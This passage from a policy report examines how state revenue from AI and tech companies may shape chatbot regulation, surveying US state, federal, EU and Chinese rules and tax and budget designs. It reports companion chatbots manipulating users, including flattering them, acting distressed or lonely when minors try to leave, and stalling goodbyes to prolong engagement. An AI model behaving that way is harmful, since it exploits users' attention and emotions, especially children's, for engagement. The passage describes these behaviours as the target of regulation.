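On the same day, Newsom signed a law that makes social media companies either remove features like infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or keep those users out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto because it thought the law would in effect ban social media for that age group. Newsom signed it despite having vetoed AB 1064 for much the same reason. Meta objected to the law, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The law put more of California's revenue at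 stake than any rule on companion apps alone would, and the state had come to depend more on stock pay from technology companies since the veto.

Between the veto and the new laws, nobody offered to replace any tax revenue. The chatbot bill did change, with limits that parents could adjust replacing a standard that few companies could be sure of meeting. OpenAI's support also made the bill easier to sign. It's hard to tell which mattered more, but neither has much to do with the state budget.

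### States with less to lose

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The report was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies. Far fewer bills have become law. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists laws passed that year in Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington, and bills awaiting a governor's signature in several other states.

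The most common requirement is that a chatbot disclose that it isn't human, which Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) found in nearly all the new laws. Oregon and Washington also limit engagement techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington's law requires companies to prevent a chatbot from acting distressed or lonely when a minor wants to end a conversation. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

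New York's new law takes effect on the same day. It bans 12 categories of "unsafe" features for minors, and the state can ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks the rules (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the banned features include any simulation of companionship and the use of personal details that a child revealed more than 12 hours earlier. Companies must also check users' ages, offer a method that doesn't require government identification, and delete the age data afterward (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

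| Law | Takes effect | Rules for minors on features that hold attention |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | A reminder every three hours to take a break |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Limits on engagement techniques |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Limits on engagement techniques, and hourly notices |
| New York S 9051B | January 2027 | No simulated companionship, and no engagement optimization that overrides safety guardrails |
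| California SB 1119 | July 2027 | Time limits, no push notifications by default, and measures against flattery and discouraging breaks |

Oregon and Washington adopted engagement limits in March 2026, about six months before California, which gives the fiscal theory a little support. Washington is home to Microsoft and Amazon but doesn't tax ordinary wages, so unlike California it doesn't collect revenue from stock pay. Legislative calendars are a simpler explanation for the delay, since Oregon's and Washington's sessions end in March, while California's runs until the end of August.

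Most states with little AI revenue have passed no law on manipulative chatbots, though they should have passed strict ones quickly if that revenue were the main obstacle. In Utah, a Republican legislator's companion chatbot bill, HB 438, stalled (Student Privacy Compass, 2026). States that earn little from AI also seem to favor notices as much as California did in 2025. Notices cost companies little and, like school education about gambling, draw few objections.

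A better test would score every bill by how far it limits engagement, then compare the scores with each state's AI revenue. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) already records whether each bill deals with the optimization of user engagement. The test would also need to account for the party in power and how many legislators work full time.

### The federal government and the states

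The strongest opposition to state AI laws has come from the federal government, which depends on AI revenue much less than California does. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

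The order called for a proposal that would let Congress override state laws, but under the order the proposal shouldn't displace child safety protections. That exception covers much of what states have done about companion chatbots, although a rule that also protected adults might fall outside it. Levy reports that Congress had still done little to regulate AI by late October 2026.

The administration said it was concerned about competition with other countries and the cost of complying with 50 different sets of rules. A state law on companion chatbots would barely affect the federal government's stake in Intel or the share it has sought of some chip sales to China. The threat to states' broadband money could matter more, because it gives even a state that earns nothing from AI a financial reason not to regulate it.

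Other parts of the federal government have treated companion chatbots as a problem. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from user engagement. The commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the effects on children mattered, but so did keeping the United States a world leader in AI.

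In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act. It would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications. A child whose parents never opened the settings might therefore have no time limit, whereas California's law sets one by default.

### Europe and China

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if a system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

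Unlike most of the American rules, the EU's ban protects adults too, but it is harder to apply. A companion app that delays a user's goodbye by a minute or two would probably not break the ban unless a regulator could connect the delay to serious harm. The EU doesn't receive Ireland's corporation tax, and most of its member states earn little from American AI companies, so the theory would predict a strict law, and the EU's law is strict on paper. But the EU also has a long record of regulating technology strictly, so it is hard to attribute much of the law's strictness to the lack of revenue.

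Regulators have sometimes acted faster by using privacy law. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023, partly because of risks to children, and later fined its developer €5 million.

China has a large AI industry. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. Under the draft, companies couldn't make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal, and they would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. They also couldn't obstruct users who asked to leave an emotional companionship service. That last rule would cover the kind of manipulative goodbyes that researchers found in American companion apps.

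Chinese government entities hold small stakes in units of some of the country's technology companies, such as ByteDance, but the stakes matter more for influence than for income. China also wants to control what chatbots say about politics, so strict rules there don't necessarily show that it puts users' welfare before money.

China's record on video games suggests that economic losses can influence regulation. In 2021 it limited minors to about three hours of online games a week, which cost the companies little because they earned most of their money from adults. In December 2023 it proposed limits on spending and a ban on daily login rewards. The two biggest game companies lost about $80 billion in market value in a day, and the proposal disappeared from the regulator's website within weeks. The government may have worried more about investors' confidence than about tax, but the broader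 rule met more resistance, as one would expect with more revenue at stake.

### Campaign money, competition and free speech

Lobbying explains California's veto better than fiscal dependence does, and campaign money may have added to the pressure. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favored strict AI laws. Meta started a similar committee for California. Both existed before the veto, so politicians knew the industry could spend heavily against them if they opposed it. But the committees were still well funded in 2026, when California and New York passed their strict laws. The industry may have found it easier to stop a bill that divided children's advocates from moderates than one that passed 39–0.

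Competition with China is a plausible reason for the federal government's position on advanced models, but it is a weak argument against limits on companion chatbots. Chatbots that beg teenagers to keep chatting don't give a country a strategic advantage, and China's own draft rules were stricter than anything in US federal law.

The First Amendment may explain why the strictest state rules cover only minors, since American courts generally allow more restrictions on speech to protect children than to protect adults. The Assembly committee's staff argued that a chatbot's words aren't necessarily any person's message, because no one decides what the model will say. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI on free speech grounds, but the case settled before a higher court could rule. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, warned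 that California's proposed ban on "excessive sycophancy" might be unconstitutional. Legislators replaced it with a similarly vague ban on praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context".

Evidence of harm was also changing. Newsom's veto message referred to "a handful of disturbing instances". In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports of manipulation and sexual conversations. Among other things, they asked the companies to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety. The Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis listed eight cases of suicide, self-harm or violence in which chatbots allegedly played a part. Most of the details came from lawsuits and press reports, so they don't show how often chatbots cause harm. But legislators often act on individual tragedies, and the new evidence probably did more to change the politics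 in California than any change in the budget.

### Could the rules do more harm than good?

Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for regulation, but thinks many states are copying bad ideas from social media laws. She opposes time limits, bans for minors and age checks for every user. She argues that age checks make companies collect more personal information, including from adults. She prefers a setting on a child's device that signals to apps that the user is underage, along with better parental controls.

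California's time limits could hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. The legal definition of a companion chatbot is so broad that a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork could reach the two-hour limit. A parent can raise the limit, but teenagers whose parents won't link an account can't get it raised. Some teenagers may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. The studies that found no average harm after a month were of adults, so they can't settle whether the limits help teenagers.

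Rules on flattery and accuracy also raise odd cases. AB 1064's opponents asked what a chatbot should say when a seven-year-old asks whether Santa is real, or a child asks whether a sick parent will die. In New York, a business group said the chatbot bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it.

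These objections are strongest against bans, time limits and age checks, and much weaker against a rule that a chatbot must let people leave when they say goodbye. That rule wouldn't limit how long anyone could use a chatbot, and if it covered everyone, companies wouldn't need to know users' ages to follow it. China's draft would have protected users of companion chatbots in this way at any age, while California's new law mainly protects children.

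## Which tax and budget rules reduce the conflict of interest?

California passed its strict 2026 chatbot law during a boom, without changing how it collects or spends money from technology companies. A government that wants to be able to pass such laws in bad years too can change its tax and budget rules beforehand. Revenue leads to leniency in stages. People use a product, their use brings in money, the government commits the money to services, and those who rely on the services try to influence the rules. Budget reforms differ mainly in which stage they interrupt.

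### Finland's gambling grants

Finland tried to interrupt the last stage. Veikkaus, a state company formed in 2017 from separate lottery, slot machine and horse racing operators, had a monopoly on gambling in mainland Finland. Ministries distributed its profits as grants to charities, sports bodies and other organizations. *Finnish Gambling and the Common Good in Addiction Policies* (Kankainen, 2024) describes interviews with people who received or managed the grants between 2015 and 2017. They largely thought the system was justified, though some said the recipients should take responsibility for gambling problems. Nobody mentioned this responsibility in 13 interviews with French organizations funded by gambling.

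The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority (2021) thought that funding grants from the profits of Veikkaus, the gambling monopoly, conflicted with the monopoly's legal purpose. EU law allows a gambling monopoly on the condition that it reduces harm. Finland had the most comprehensive monopoly in the world, yet its gambling losses per resident were the fourth highest. Players lost €1.7 billion in total in 2019. Seriously trying to reduce those losses would shrink the grants and leave recipients unable to plan, but without such an effort Veikkaus had no good claim to be a monopoly. The authority recommended paying the profits into the general state budget and funding the organizations from there, so that their income wouldn't depend on how much people lost. It also wanted the government's ownership role in Veikkaus to move from the prime minister's office to the health ministry, which already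 had that role for Alko, the state alcohol company.

Moving gambling revenue from earmarked grants to the general budget helps because any fall in that revenue is then a small share of the total. Suppose a charity gets half its income from gambling grants, while a treasury gets 2% of its revenue from gambling. If players lose 10% less, the charity's income falls by 5%, and it would have to lay someone off. The treasury's revenue falls by only 0.2%, which officials would hardly notice.

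In 2022 the government detached the grants from gambling revenue, with effect from 2024, a change Kankainen calls "previously unimaginable". By then the recipients had their own reasons to accept it. In 2019 the press had condemned a Veikkaus advertising campaign as irresponsible, and some of the organizations had begun to distance themselves from the system. Finland had also started requiring most gamblers to identify themselves, which reduced both gambling revenue and the grants.

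The order of events makes it hard to credit the budget reform with any restriction. Finland began requiring identification while the grants still depended on gambling. After it decided to separate them, its next big reform was to open part of the market. According to *Renewal of the Finnish gambling legislation* (Nikkinen, 2025), Finns were spending €520–590 million a year on foreign sites, about half of all their online gambling. In March 2025 the government proposed to let licensed private companies offer online betting, slots and horse racing from 2027. License holders would have to limit access for customers who showed signs of a gambling problem, which foreign sites don't have to do. But the government also wanted to maintain its gambling income, and it admitted that the reform would probably increase marketing. Veikkaus would keep its slot machines in ordinary shops, where, as Nikkinen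 points out, people with a gambling problem can't easily avoid them.

Finland removed the conflict of interest for its charities but not for its treasury. In a 2023 survey, 2.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending, and a treasury that takes a share of gambling losses still depends heavily on those people for that revenue. Norway had done the reverse in 1992, when its treasury gave up its share of gambling revenue to sport, culture and research. Jensen thinks this later freed politicians to act against slot machines. Either arrangement leaves somebody with an interest in the revenue, but the general budget still looks like the safer place for it, provided that gambling supplies only a small part of the budget and that a ministry with no revenue target writes the rules.

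### Saving the windfall

A government can also keep revenue from engagement-maximizing AI out of its regular spending, so that it won't have to lay off staff such as nurses when that revenue falls.

Ireland, where three groups of companies pay almost half of all corporation tax, set up two savings funds in 2024, one for long-term costs such as pensions and the other for infrastructure, climate and nature projects. But Brian Cronin of the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council calculates that the government will save only €1 in every €8 of corporation tax between 2026 and 2030 (*Government plans to spend almost 90% of corporate tax windfall, says Ifac*, The Irish Times). On 2025 receipts of €32.9 billion, that would be about €4.1 billion a year, less than a quarter of the €18.8 billion that the finance department considers "excess" this year. Seamus Coffey, the council's chair, expects receipts to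 pass €40 billion by 2030 without any increase in the budget surplus, which means that corporation tax is "being baked into spending".

California's constitution requires the state to put 0.75% of its General Fund taxes (the taxes that pay for most public services) into a rainy day fund every year, and more when taxes on investment gains are unusually high. Because the rule is in the constitution, a governor can't simply plan to save less. Until now, the deposits could stop once the fund reached 10% of those taxes. Voters approved Proposition 2 on November 3 (Yu, *Prop. 2*, 2026), which raises this threshold to 20% and requires larger deposits during stock market booms (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Proposition 2*, 2026).

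A full fund would help a lot in a crash but wouldn't cover all the revenue lost in a severe one. The Legislative Analyst's Office says that in a bad recession, the revenue lost over several years can add up to half of a normal year's revenue or more. A fund worth 20% of a year's taxes would replace at most about two-fifths of that. The formula also misses part of the AI boom, because the extra deposits depend on taxes on investment gains, and stock pay counts as wages. California gets roughly $14 billion a year from stock pay at its big technology companies, but only the basic 0.75% of that, or about $105 million, has to go into the fund.

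Opponents of Proposition 2 argued that saving more would encourage state leaders to spend more, according to LAist's *California has more revenue than expected thanks to AI* (2026). In the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, they argued that the measure "guarantees more spending, not savings". That is an exaggeration, since reserves will grow, but some details support them. Deposits no longer count toward the state's constitutional spending limit until the state withdraws them, which makes rebates to taxpayers less likely. The measure also requires the state to match each deposit with an extra payment toward debts until 2040, and it lets the state use these payments to cover money it already owes to schools and community colleges.

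A state can also spend its savings before it needs them. California can withdraw money from the fund only in a budget emergency, but the governor declares the emergency and the legislature approves the withdrawal, so the officials who want to spend the money also decide when they can.

If a new law on chatbots cost California $140 million a year in income tax, the legislature couldn't use such a fund to cover the loss, because it wouldn't be a budget emergency. Saving helps indirectly, by leaving the state with fewer commitments that it can't easily cut. Norway's payment to its charities after the slot machine ban helped the ban's supporters more, because it covered the exact loss that the charities would otherwise have fought over.

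### A charge for each user

Tax design affects how much a government's revenue depends on how people use a product. Chicago, the first US city to tax social media companies directly, charges a platform 50 cents a month for each active user after the first 100,000. According to WTTW News' *Lawsuit Aims to Block Chicago’s New Social Media Tax* (2026), the city expected to raise $31 million and reserved all of it for mental health services.

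Illinois has adopted a similar charge that starts in January 2027. Keith Staats, who runs the Taxpayers' Federation of Illinois and testified against the plan, lists the rates in *3 New Taxes for the Digital Age* (2026). The rates rise with the size of the platform, from 10 cents a month for each user above 100,000 to 50 cents for each user above a million. A platform with three million users in Illinois would pay $1,165,000 a month, or about $14 million a year. If it lost a tenth of its users, its bill would fall by 13%, because the lost users would be those taxed at the highest rate.

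Under both charges, someone who scrolls for ten hours a day brings in no more than someone who scrolls for ten minutes, so a rule that shortened sessions without driving people away would cost the government nothing. Illinois is also introducing a 10% tax on what companies earn from ads that use personal information. That tax lacks this advantage because it will bring in more the longer people stay. WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026) puts the expected revenue at $200 million a year from the user charge and between $200 million and $800 million from the ad tax.

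A per-user charge gives the company no reason to change its product, though. The company can't lower its bill by removing autoplay, only by having fewer users.

Chicago's experience also shows how fast a new tax can become part of a budget. The city expected a lawsuit, so it saved all of the first year's revenue. It now expects the tax to raise $48.6 million in 2026, nearly 57% above its forecast. WTTW News' *Johnson’s Proposed Budget Spends $66.2M* (2026) reports that Mayor Brandon Johnson's 2027 budget would spend $66.2 million of the tax revenue and keep $31.2 million in reserve. Part of the money would pay for 178 new public health employees, who would staff a reopened mental health clinic, track infectious diseases and answer some emergency calls. Nicole Lee, a member of the city council, worried that "we may have to return money we have already spent". Even if the city wins in court,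 those 178 salaries would depend on how many people in Chicago use social media.

### A tax that companies can escape

In September 2026 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced the In Real Life Act. It would tax the digital advertising revenue of large social media companies that use automated systems to promote content based on people's personal data. MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) lists rates from 10% to 50%. According to Murphy's *Murphy Introduces Landmark IRL Act Proposal To Combat Social Isolation* (2026), the top rate would apply to ad revenue above $10 billion, and the first $500 million would be exempt. A company that switched off its personalized feed, for example by showing posts in chronological order, would owe nothing. A company could also lower its rate by breaking itself up.

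A hypothetical platform has 10 million users and earns $1 billion a year from ads. If it switches off its personalized feed, it loses 5% of its users and 25% of its ad revenue. This example compares annual amounts under three options: a charge of 50 cents per user per month, ignoring any exemption; a 40% ad tax that applies with or without the feed; and a 40% ad tax that the platform escapes by switching off the feed.

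| Tax | Government gets, feed on | Government gets, feed off | Company keeps, feed on | Company keeps, feed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per user per month | $60 million | $57 million | $940 million | $693 million |
| 40% of all ad revenue | $400 million | $300 million | $600 million | $450 million |
| 40% of ad revenue, only with the feed on | $400 million | $0 | $600 million | $750 million |

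With the first two taxes, the company loses money if it switches off the feed, so it won't. With the third, it gains $150 million. The company gains from switching off the feed whenever the tax rate, *t*, is greater than the share of ad revenue it would lose without the feed, *d*, which is 25% here.

A government that wanted to change the product would set the rate well above 25%, while one that wanted money would set it just below, at 24%, and collect $240 million a year from a company that had no reason to change anything. Legislators don't know *d*, and the companies, which can estimate it much better, have a strong incentive to argue for a low rate. Murphy's lower rates might be too low to change the behavior of the smaller platforms. But a company like Meta could hardly keep paying the 50% rate on its ad revenue, since Meta's profit in the second quarter of 2026 was about 27% of that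 revenue.

Murphy's bill would put the tax revenue into a Social Capital Fund for parks, libraries, festivals, youth sports and other things that bring people together. Local and tribal governments would get three-quarters of the fund by formula and could compete with charities and membership organizations for the rest. One of the bill's supporters, the head of the Foundation for Social Connection Action Network, called it a "serious, sustainable investment" and complained that the country had no sustained funding for the problem. But the fund would not be sustainable if the tax worked, because companies would drop their personalized feeds and owe no tax. A town that relied on the grants would therefore have a reason to hope that companies kept the feeds.

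A House bill from Representative Jake Auchincloss (2025) has the same problem, without the same way of avoiding it. It would tax digital advertising and divide the revenue among three funds, including one for local journalism. Auchincloss also wants to use the money for tutoring and vocational schools. He cites an estimate by Harvard researchers that people under 18 generated nearly $11 billion of ad revenue for six platforms in 2022. If children spent less time on those platforms, the tax would raise less money for tutoring.

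An escapable tax also changes only the feature it targets. A feed that shows posts in chronological order, for example, can still have infinite scroll and autoplay. For companion chatbots, a government could tax subscriptions and in-app purchases unless an independent test found that the chatbot didn't try to keep people talking after they said goodbye. At least one app has already passed a similar test, so companies could meet the condition, but they might then find other ways to keep people from leaving that the test didn't cover.

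### Fixed payments and harm estimates

Fixed payments, like Meta's guaranteed installments, completely break the link between use and revenue. But a state awaiting its next installment still needs the company to be able to pay, which is why so many attorneys general sided with Philip Morris over its appeal bond. A single upfront payment avoids that problem and is also harder to build into a yearly budget, although a government could still offer leniency in return for it.

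The case for banning the sale of future payments is mixed. A state that sells ten years of payments can spend the proceeds in one, leaving later legislatures to pay for whatever it started. But a ban on tobacco bonds would have left states with the risk of falling cigarette sales, and therefore with a financial interest in those sales. A ban makes more sense for fixed payments like Meta's, because the main danger in selling those is overspending.

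Another option is to require an estimate of harm next to every official estimate of revenue. This changes what officials see when they make a decision, without changing the revenue itself. It could matter a lot, because a finance ministry's break-even tax rate depends on how much of the harm it counts. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority recommended something similar in 2021. It wanted the government to regularly weigh the benefits and harms of gambling, test new protections by experiment, and make Veikkaus share its player data with researchers.

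Harm estimates work best for products that researchers have studied for decades. For companion chatbots, they could easily backfire. The largest experiment so far found no average effect on adults' emotional health after a month, so an official estimate based on current evidence might be close to zero for adults, with a note that the effects of years of heavy use are unknown. A finance ministry could compare that estimate with a precise revenue figure and conclude that the rule wasn't worth the lost revenue. A range would show the uncertainty better than a single number, and company data on the heaviest users would be more useful than either.

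### What reformers would have to give up

Moving revenue into the general budget could make a new tax harder to pass, because voters and legislators often support a tax for what it will fund. Murphy's bill has the support of groups that build playgrounds and public spaces, and they probably wouldn't campaign for a tax that went to the treasury. If a corrective tax can't pass without earmarking, earmarking may be worth accepting. The harm depends on what the money buys. A town can build a playground once, with some maintenance afterward, and won't have to close it if the tax stops, but Chicago's 178 employees will need to be paid every year.

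These taxes also carry a legal risk. NetChoice, a technology trade association, is suing over the Chicago and Illinois taxes, relying partly on a federal law against discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. In the Chicago case it also cites a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper used by large newspapers. That argument might be stronger against Murphy's bill, because whether a company owes the tax depends on how it chooses the content people see.

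A tax can also make a product look more respectable. In Finland, the good causes funded by gambling helped justify the monopoly for years. Something similar has come up in Chicago, where council member William Hall, who compares social media companies to cigarette makers, argued that the companies accepted the tax as an investment in mental health because they were already paying it. NetChoice policy director Patrick Hedger replied that Minnesota's newspapers had also paid their tax until the Supreme Court ruled against it. Hedger is right that paying a tax doesn't mean agreeing with it, but a company that pays for a city's mental health clinic can mention the clinic whenever someone proposes a limit on its product, and the clinic's staff may not want to contradict the company.
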